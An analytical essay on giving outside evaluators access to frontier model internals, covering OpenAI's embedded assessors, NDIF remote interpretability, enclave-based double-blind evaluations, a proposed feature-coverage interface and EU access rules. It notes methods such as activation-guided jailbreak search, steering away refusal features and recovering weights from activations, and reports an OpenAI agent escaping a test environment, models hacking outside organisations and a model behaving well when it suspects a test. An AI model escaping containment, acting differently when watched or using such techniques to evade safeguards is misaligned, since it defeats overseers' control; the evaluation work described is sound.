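Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The researchers will have access to internal signals from the training process, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's summary of Goodfire's announcement. In this work, which Goodfire calls "model forensics", the company will analyse the model's computations during training for known risks and unusual behaviour, and try to find problems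 that ordinary monitoring misses.

Neither OpenAI nor Goodfire describes the technique in detail in the passages that thezvi and ITHome report. One obvious approach is to run the same texts through successive checkpoints and look for features that grow stronger, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

In this monitoring, the texts come from the training run, so the team sees whatever the model does in those training tasks. Activation-guided red-teaming would instead search for new prompts. A red team might take a feature that had grown during training, have another model write prompts that activate it strongly, and check whether the replies were harmful. Goodfire's access would probably be enough for this, since scoring prompts requires only reading activations, but neither company has announced this kind of search.

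The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the comparison seems fair. Working this way makes sense because the findings go straight to people who can act on them, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI's models unless the published findings include enough detail for others to check.

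Several facts that would settle how close this comes to independent testing are missing from these accounts:

- whether Goodfire may train new dictionaries on OpenAI's activations, or has to use OpenAI's
- whether it may keep a dictionary after the work ends, and use it on later models
- whether it may publish features, with their labels and the texts that activate them
- whether METR, Apollo or Transluce may use the platform for their own questions
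- how long the work lasts, and who approves what Goodfire publishes

The first two matter because whoever trains a dictionary makes choices that change the coverage score. If Goodfire trained its own dictionaries but had to leave them at OpenAI, nobody outside could recompute the score, though the other assessors could still use the dictionaries on site. Both Goodfire's researchers and OpenAI would have to agree to that.

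Even with permission to publish features, Goodfire might hold some back. Jiang and colleagues suspected that it had removed many harmful features from its public Llama dictionary. Goodfire would have a sensible reason to remove them, since attackers could use them to search for jailbreaks, but external red-teamers would lose access to them too.

### Commercial ties

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the company several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. ITHome, relaying the same reporting, writes that a senior OpenAI executive proposed an acquisition for more than $5 billion or another commercial arrangement. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February.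 Its management thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

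A company that hopes to sell its platform to OpenAI, or that might one day reconsider an offer, has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. But Goodfire turned down $5 billion and has other potential customers, so it is less dependent on OpenAI than a small nonprofit that relies on OpenAI for access. These ties would matter most if Goodfire had to tell the public whether a model was safe, but OpenAI has given it a different job.

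Transluce, in line with METR's usual practice, is not accepting payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover compute and provide devices and workspace. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price and argues that evaluators should be paid, as they are in established industries. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Under that policy, Apollo would normally charge OpenAI for this work, but the opening paragraphs of its announcement of the pilot don't mention payment.

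### What METR had asked for

In October, a month before the agreements, METR described its view of a proper alignment assessment. It proposed a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. It also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

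METR's assessment covers one very large training run, a scope that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is narrower than METR proposed. METR can sample the run's checkpoints and read its transcripts and monitoring records. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, should be broader, but OpenAI and METR have not yet agreed on what it will cover.

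The difference matters for incidents that happened elsewhere. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Apollo's question about internal use may cover some of these incidents, but an assessment of one training run will cover only those connected to that run.

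A researcher would need training code and infrastructure to record activations during a run, for instance by adding a few lines that save one layer's output for every thousandth transcript. Under METR's proposal, an assessor could have done this without negotiating separately for activations. OpenAI's general list of resources that assessors may receive, "based on what each evaluation needs", includes source code, but the published description of METR's access does not.

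### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly judge the agreements by Altman's promise. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has a list of approved contacts. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, the team has to bring the company in before a substantive conversation, so that person could hardly report a problem quietly.

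Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi says none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator, but he still welcomes the agreements as a first step. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the investigators examine.

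Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired accuse the company of retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. The three have a grievance, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors.

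OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also says the assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask it to confirm things they have learned informally.

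OpenAI's point about the lack of agreed standards is only partly convincing. Evaluators have published minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, and Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Neither is binding or widely agreed on, so OpenAI is right that it has no standard template. But it does not need one to give an assessor the same access as an employee, because it already decides what its employees can see. Its stronger arguments are that outsiders who may later work with competitors pose a greater risk than employees do, and that it makes sense to start with short pilots.

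How OpenAI handles the first requests for more access will be better evidence of its intentions than the initial terms. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January if it starts on time, and its report will list the requests that OpenAI declined. Goodfire's work has no announced date and no promise of such a list, even though it is the only one of the four certain to involve activations.

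## Serving activations without handing over the weights

A developer can give a few outsiders deeper access by embedding them in the company, as OpenAI is doing. It can also keep the model on its own servers and let testers use it through an interface that allows only some operations. Toby Shevlane proposed this in 2022 as "structured access", which Charnock and colleagues define as controlled access through interfaces that expand what a tester can do while protecting against misuse. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager called in 2023 for interfaces that show researchers more of a model than commercial ones do.

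An ordinary commercial interface already lets customers send prompts without downloading the model. An interface for activation-guided testing would add a few operations, such as reading one hidden layer or scoring a prompt against a dictionary. The developer could choose which of these to allow for each test. This fits the argument in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) that different safety questions need different levels of access.

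### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), developed by Northeastern University in the United States, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change their internals remotely. Few academics can run such models themselves, because a model with 530 billion parameters needs a terabyte of GPU memory just to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found about 61% of those since February 2023 still studied small, much weaker models.

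Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a Python library. The code names a point in the model, such as the input to one step of layer 16, and specifies what to read or overwrite there. Before running the code, NNsight converts it into an intervention graph, which records the operations and where they attach to the model's own computation. Some connections copy values from the model into the researcher's operations, and others write results back into the model. A value cannot change a step that it depends on, which rules out loops.

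The library then converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which passes it to the machines that hold the model. Those machines run the model with the extra operations included, and the researcher's computer downloads only the values marked for saving in the code. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and used three lines of code to set three neurons in layer 16 to 10. The model then produced "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

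A coverage request could work the same way. The code would read one hidden layer, run an SAE on it on NDIF's server, and save only the index numbers of the active features, so the activations would never leave the server.

Sending the code to the model also saves time. Petals, an earlier system, spreads a model over many users' computers, and researchers edit its activations on their own machines, so the hidden states have to be sent back and forth. NDIF was much faster at this kind of edit in a direct comparison. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, it was also faster than running the model on one's own cluster node. Anthropic has a comparable internal tool, Garçon, which lets its staff insert arbitrary code. This makes it unsafe for users to share one copy of the model, so each needs their own.

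In April 2026, NDIF offered free access keys for several sizes of Llama 3.1 and for DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, an image generator, and an offer to deploy other models on demand, including training checkpoints. In June, NNsight's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, still included a sample request to NDIF.

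In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, which let customers search, read and steer SAE features, rather than raw activations, of Llama models that Goodfire hosted. This is close to what a coverage tester would want from the developer of a closed model.

NDIF does not host closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer the same kind of access, but a company would have to change several things. NNsight code refers to layers by name and needs a description of the model's structure, which many developers keep secret. NDIF also lets users work only with a copy of the parameters, so that one user can't alter the model for everyone else. That is enough when the parameters are public, but the host of a closed model would also have to stop users from saving the copy.

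Even if a host blocks access to the weights, a tester could calculate some of them from raw activations. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers x by a fixed matrix of weights W to get a new list y. If x has 10,000 numbers, a tester who saves both x and y for 10,000 sufficiently different tokens can solve for W, exactly apart from rounding. With 4,096 numbers in y and 2 bytes per number, this takes less than 300 MB of saved activations. A host that returns raw activations from a closed model would therefore have to restrict which points in the model a tester can read, as well as how much data.

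### What an enclave guarantees

With NDIF, researchers have to trust the host, which sees their code and prompts and could return false results. A secure enclave reduces this need. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so the machine's owner cannot read what is inside.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two guarantees. Privacy means that a cloud provider cannot see the data its computers are processing. Veracity means that the provider cannot run a different program from the one the customer requested and pass off the results as real.

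Both depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. For privacy, the chip creates a separate key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

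To let users verify the software inside the enclave, the chip produces a signed report called an attestation. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. Before sending any data, a user compares these hashes with the expected ones. The user also supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

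A hash shows only that the software has not changed, and the user still has to know which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer above the chip's firmware to have a reproducible build, so anyone can rebuild it from public source code and get the same hash. One honest person can expose a swap by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

The user still has to trust somebody, because the chip's lowest layers are closed-source and the guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude or the chip's secrets leak.

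### Why encryption alone doesn't blind both sides

An enclave protects one customer from the owner of the machine. In an evaluation, two customers share the enclave, and they also want protection from each other. The developer wants to hide the weights from the tester, and the tester wants to hide the prompts from the developer, who might train on them by accident or on purpose.

When the program is simple, the two parties can agree on it openly. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires write a short open-source program that takes both balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation and then uploads their balance.

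In a model evaluation, the programs are secret too, because the developer's code for running the model reveals how it is built and the tester's grading code may reveal the test method. Code inside the enclave handles the data in plain text, so if hidden code could open a network connection, it could send the tester's prompts to the developer even though the memory is encrypted.

Trask and colleagues deal with this by letting each side redact parts of its code, provided the redacted parts call only functions from an agreed list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, is public and cannot reach the network, so nobody needs to see the order in which a developer combines such functions. A tool called syft-restrict checks the redacted code against the list. The enclave runs the evaluation only after both sides have approved the code and agreed on who receives the results.

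Restricting the functions stops hidden code from sending data over the network, but the code could still mix information about the prompts into the results. It therefore matters that the developer doesn't receive the results in detail.

### The 2026 pilots

Google DeepMind announced two evaluations of this kind on 27 August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the first. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second, using private prompts meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. Both used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that handles the uploads and approvals.

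AVERI's prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, so no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The evaluation ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud, with Intel's memory encryption on the host. Google could not see the prompts or replies, and AVERI could not see the weights. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the replies, according to MINT Research, and gave Google a confidential report. The partners published no safety score, so the pilots give the public evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

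Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between this and the full design. Some of Gemini's code remained proprietary because rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI accepted that nobody could check all of the code against the list. Google publishes reference hashes for the operating system, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds.

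Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services sign and verify the enclave's attestation report, so AVERI had to trust the company more than an ideal version of the scheme would require. The setup probably protects well against accidental leaks into training data, which is one of its main purposes, but it protects less well against a company determined to cheat.

The evaluation still went further than earlier trials. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute tested the approach with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that that trial showed which security features were missing, but protected no real secrets. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck now is people's time for legal agreements and code review. Larger models would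 also need encrypted clusters of many machines, which the team plans to try next.

### Reading internals inside an enclave

The published accounts of the two pilots describe tests of the model's replies and don't mention activations. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a version that would allow an auditor to capture activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to the input, while controls restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a trial of this design on Tinfoil, their company's enclave platform. The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. Because GLM-5.1 is open-weight, the trial tested the engineering without needing a developer to agree to share a secret model.

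Confidential mode made runs with activation capture 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for normal serving. The table gives timings for a single configuration, probably for a model other than GLM-5.1, whose slowdowns are listed separately (6.7% for normal serving and 33.4% with activation capture).

| Setup | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
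| Step by step, nothing captured | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Step by step, activations captured | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Most of the slowdown comes from how the capture tool works. In normal serving, the computer records the GPU's instructions for one token and replays the recording with a single command. The code that copies out activations can't run during a replay, so the tool turns recording off and sends hundreds of instructions one at a time. Confidential mode slows each one because it encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU.

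The 38% understates how much capturing activations slows a model down, because running the model step by step is slow even without an enclave. Confidential capture took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as ordinary serving, which took 0.445 seconds. This matters little for a suite of a few thousand prompts but could limit a search that tries millions. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using the slow mode only for the layers being read, which might recover much of the lost speed.

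### An illustrative coverage interface

Coverage testing needs far less access than Pour Demain's design allows. The interface below is illustrative, and its sizes match the dictionary Li and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B (65,536 features and activations of 4,096 numbers).

The tester sends a prompt. The host runs the model, takes the activations at an agreed layer, and passes them through the SAE's encoder. It then returns the reply and a string of 65,536 bits, with a 1 for every feature that passed its threshold on any token.

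The string of 65,536 bits takes about 8 KB. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the raw activations of the same layer take 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 8.2 MB, which is 1,000 times as much. For 10,000 such prompts, the host would send 82 MB of bits instead of 82 GB of activations. The encoder adds about 268 million multiplications per token, which is little extra computing for a model with 8 billion weights.

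The host could also return something smaller or larger than this.

| Returned for a 1,000-token prompt | Size | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The number of features that no earlier prompt activated | A few bytes | Decide whether to keep the prompt |
| One bit per feature | 8 KB | Compute coverage, count pairs of features, compare prompts |
| One 8-bit strength per feature | 66 KB | Also see how close the prompt came to each threshold |
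| One layer's raw activations | 8.2 MB | Also run another dictionary, a probe or the RACC criteria |

With the bits, the tester can run the coverage search described at the start, from scoring a suite to discarding redundant prompts. They can also look for features that correlate with failures. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 prompts drew harmful replies, and one feature was active on 31 of those 40 but on only 1% of the rest. The tester would then write more prompts that activate that feature.

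With so many features, some will seem related to the failures by chance. If every feature were active on a random 1% of prompts, about three of the 65,536 would be active on five or more of the 40 failures. A tester should therefore look for candidates in half of the failures and check them on the other half.

The bits also let a tester compare two checkpoints, as long as the host uses the same dictionary for both. If a prompt activates a feature about fake scenarios in the later checkpoint but not in the earlier one, the tester knows to examine that prompt. Anthropic's team made this kind of comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an assessor with an interface like this could do it remotely.

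With only a bit per feature, though, a prompt that reached 90% of the threshold looks the same as one that reached none of it, so a tester who wants to activate a particular feature has to find a working prompt by luck. Sending feature strengths would let the tester keep the prompts that come closest and reword them. At 66 KB, the strengths would still take 1/125 of the space of the raw activations.

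### What takes more than feature bits

Training a new dictionary takes the most data. At 8,192 bytes per token, the 113 million tokens used to train Li and colleagues' dictionary would come to roughly 0.9 TB of activations, and 500 million tokens to about 4 TB. NNsight requests can include training loops, so the tester could train the dictionary on the host's machines instead of downloading the activations. The finished dictionary would stay there, but the tester would still make the choices that affect the coverage score.

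Developers may not want to share gradients, which also help attackers find jailbreaks. The host could instead run a gradient-guided search itself. The tester would name a feature and a computing limit, and the host would return the best prompts it found, but not the gradients. This would take more of the host's computing than scoring finished prompts, because each search tests many candidates.

A tester could steer the model by sending the host a feature's number and the value to hold it at, and the host would return the steered reply. Testers need steering to learn whether the feature active on 31 of the 40 failures causes them. Steering reveals little about how the model is built, but it carries a larger risk of misuse, because someone could suppress a refusal feature and get answers to harmful requests. The host could limit steering to features that both sides have approved, or allow it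 only inside an enclave with a cap on reply length.

### Leaks, copying and misuse

Developers worry most about someone stealing the model or learning how they built it. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues cite research that inferred a model's internal dimensions from the word probabilities it returned. A language model's last step is to multiply its final hidden layer, a list of d numbers, by a fixed matrix to get one score for each possible next token. The lists of scores can differ in only d independent ways, however many replies someone collects, and counting these ways gives d.

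Raw activations reveal d directly because it is the length of each list. Feature bits don't, and they also leave out the strengths and token positions. But a tester could recover some of the positions by sending the first token of a text, then the first two, and so on, to see where each feature first became active. This takes 1,000 requests for a 1,000-token text. A cap on requests limits both this and attempts to train a copy of the model on its replies and features.

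Small outputs also slow down direct theft. A model with 744 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 TB at 2 bytes per parameter. An attacker who hid pieces of the weights in the feature bits would need more than 180 million requests to extract them all, which a host would be very unlikely to miss.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an evaluator who misuses the model, for example by using a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. They list safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who connected and what they did, and limiting people to the access their role requires. Contracts can add penalties for leaks. These safeguards assume that the developer can see what the tester is doing, which a double-blind test is designed to prevent.

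One way around this is to put the monitoring inside the enclave. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes running an open-source language model in an enclave, so that a lab can monitor for agreed dangers and outsiders can verify the monitoring's limits. In a double-blind test, a model like this could stop a session without showing the developer any prompts. But it would have trouble telling a malicious tester from a red-teamer, since both send harmful requests. Signs of actual use, such as long sessions that develop one working exploit, might be better evidence than the content of individual prompts.

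Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as memory use and shared caches, that a host can watch from outside. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies what a host can learn this way from an Intel enclave, and notes that most deployments exclude side channels from the attacks they plan for. The pilots with Gemini used the same Intel technology. A coverage interface has a small advantage here, because its 65,536 bits take the same space for every prompt, while a list of active features varies in length.

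### Checking an untrustworthy host

A developer could also cheat the tester. Extra 1s would make the suite look more thorough than it is, and the tester might stop early. Extra 0s would hide features that embarrass the developer. Careful manipulation of this kind is hard to spot, as were the swapped responses in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

A tester can check for hidden features through the interface alone by sending prompts whose features are already known, such as passages the developer has published as examples for a feature. If the developer hides 1% of the features and each of 300 test prompts targets a different feature picked at random, at least one prompt will target a hidden feature about 95% of the time. A developer would be more likely to hide features about weapons or deception, so the tester should pick most of the targets from those.

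The tester can also check the answers for consistency. In a language model, later tokens don't affect the activations of earlier ones, so every feature active on the first half of a text must also be active on the whole text. A host that invents bits at random would quickly fail this check. The tester would have to exclude the tokens the chat format adds after each message and allow for rounding in features near their thresholds.

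Neither check would catch a host that runs every computation correctly but on the wrong model, such as an earlier checkpoint that behaves better. Catching this requires attestation. The enclave would include a hash of the weights in its signed report, and the tester would compare it with the hash the developer had published for the checkpoint being tested. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that lets users verify which model they are dealing with, even if the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

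The developer should commit to the feature list in the same way. Before the tester sends the first prompt, the developer would publish a hash of the dictionary, its thresholds and the list of excluded features. It could then not switch to a narrower dictionary after seeing the first results, or drop features that the tester's prompts had failed to activate. Without an enclave, someone would later have to check the file against the hash, which an embedded assessor could do on site. The hash doesn't show whether the dictionary was any good, so the tester would still want the reconstruction error for each prompt, which adds only 2 bytes.

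Even an attested checkpoint may differ from the model that customers use. A tester could send the same prompts to both, with randomness switched off, and compare the replies. But the public product also has a system prompt and safety filters, which could cause a mismatch even if the underlying model were the same. For the comparison to mean much, the developer would need to run the enclave copy with the same system prompt and filters.

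## The EU Code of Practice and other rules on testers' access

Developers have so far mostly decided for themselves whether to give outside testers an interface for reading activations, but the European Union has begun to limit that choice. Developers that sign its Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "adequate access" to their models. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to demand access for its own evaluations and fine developers that refuse.

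### Outside evaluations under the Code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company can show that it meets these duties. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

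Before releasing such a model, a signatory must evaluate it for every systemic risk the signatory has identified. These always include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and must check how well the safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Activation-guided red-teaming would fit both requirements. The company's own staff and independent external evaluators must each run evaluations.

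One appendix covers the resources for both groups. Evaluation teams get access to the model "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" (the raw scores behind word probabilities), along with the model's reasoning text and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They also get relevant training data, past test results, computing resources and engineering support. Under the same appendix, at least 20 business days for evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

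Signatories promise narrower access after release. They give some external evaluators free use of the most capable version on the market, its reasoning text and a version with the fewest safeguards, but they don't promise activations or gradients. The publication terms are better than those OpenAI has used for its testers. Signatories normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as not misusing customers' data.

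The Code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external evaluations without the evaluators' permission. A developer would usually need this permission for coverage testing, because running the prompts through its own feature dictionary is arguably a form of analysis.

### What "as appropriate" allows

Whether a tester gets activations depends on the words "as appropriate." The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Many summaries omit this qualification. The Future of Life Institute (2025), for instance, lists activations and gradients as examples of the access that signatories will provide, which makes the commitment sound firmer than it is.

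A developer could argue that testers don't need activations because they can learn enough from a model's replies. This argument is weak when testers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is stronger for coverage scoring, which has not yet been shown to find more failures.

The definition of best practice doesn't help testers either. It covers the methods that model providers accept as the best, so withholding activations from outsiders is consistent with best practice as long as no provider shares them. "State of the art" is a more demanding standard because it refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

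A better argument for testers is that the Code applies the same appendix to internal and external teams. Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, a report describing the access it gave each team. If the internal team used activations to look for deception and the external team received only the model's replies, the AI Office can see the difference and ask for an explanation. The public might not see the difference, because signatories publish only a summary and can remove sensitive commercial information.

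The developer also picks the external evaluators, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. This requirement could raise questions about arrangements such as Anthropic's with Faculty.

### When a developer can skip the outside evaluation

A signatory can go without external evaluators for a given risk in two cases. One is when it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had recommended this rule, with outside assessment as the default and an exemption only after a four-week search.

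The Code adds an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code's publication in July 2025, or one that has been through the full risk assessment, provided the signatory knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm.
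- It scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It has no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would foreseeably make the risk materially worse.

This exemption saves effort on minor updates, but it relies on what the developer already knows. Suppose a developer retrains a model's refusals and accidentally opens a gap for requests in one language. If benchmark scores stay the same and nobody notices the gap, the update qualifies for the exemption. Comparing active features in the old and new versions might reveal a change worth investigating, but the exemption removes the outside tester who would ask for that comparison.

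The reference model may also never have had an outside evaluation, for example because the company released it before the Code existed or failed to find an evaluator. If a model no longer counts as a safe reference, the signatory has six months to find another or to complete every step it skipped for the models that relied on the old one.

### The Commission's power to demand access

Until its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, by May 2026 OpenAI had offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had not led to access. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

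The power to demand access comes from Article 92 of the AI Act. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for failing to provide access.

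The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets rules for applying Article 92. It allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Article 92 does not mention activations, but in practice this wording should cover reading activations and steering. The access can include everything the company's own employees have. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators that level of access in September, but OpenAI's November agreements did not provide it.

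Under the regulation, a decision can set minimum speeds for access, which would matter for activation-guided testing because capturing activations is slow. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company doesn't learn which prompts the evaluators tried. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, though, so a developer might be able to challenge a demand for full weights to answer a question about one feature.

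An evaluator working for the Commission could probably train a new dictionary on the developer's activations, which would settle the problem of who chooses the features. However, these rules don't give METR or a university group its own right of access. The experts work on the Commission's behalf and must keep business secrets confidential, so the public may learn little from their findings.

Finding experts could be difficult too. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the developer under evaluation, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The testers who know most about frontier models tend to have such contracts, as OpenAI's four embedded assessors do. These contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, and the Commission can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel.

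| Rule | Internals named | Who chooses the testers | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code, before release | Activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | The developer | No fine in the Code itself, but the AI Office can demand information and then evaluate the model |
| The Code, after release | None | The developer, using published criteria | The same |
| Article 92 and its implementing rules | Weights and "system state" | The Commission | A fine |

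Besides fining a developer, the Commission can temporarily keep its model off the market in urgent cases. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

### First use of the new powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

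The Commission did not name the recipients of the first set of requests. In October, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, described requests on the same three subjects. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them after the companies' models hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that the Commission has questioned the two companies about safety incidents.

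Insufficient information is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission could demand access next, though none of these accounts reports such a demand. Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, possibly because the OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and was not working for a customer in Europe. If the Act did not apply, the Commission would be unable to use its strongest powers in the kind of case that led OpenAI to invite assessors in.

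### Reading the Code as three access levels

The Code doesn't specify when activations are appropriate, so Charnock and colleagues proposed an answer in January 2026. They define three access levels and match each to a standard in the glossary's definition. Every level also includes information about the model, such as its system prompt and safeguards, and higher levels include more of it.

| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Time | Coverage scoring |
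|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Best practice | Prompts and replies, training checkpoints, reasoning text, versions without refusal training or filters | At least 20 business days | Only with a reader model |
| AL2, grey-box | State of the art | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, responses of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Only with a reader model |
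| AL3, white-box | More innovative | Also full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards the tester's own objective | More than 20 business days | Yes |

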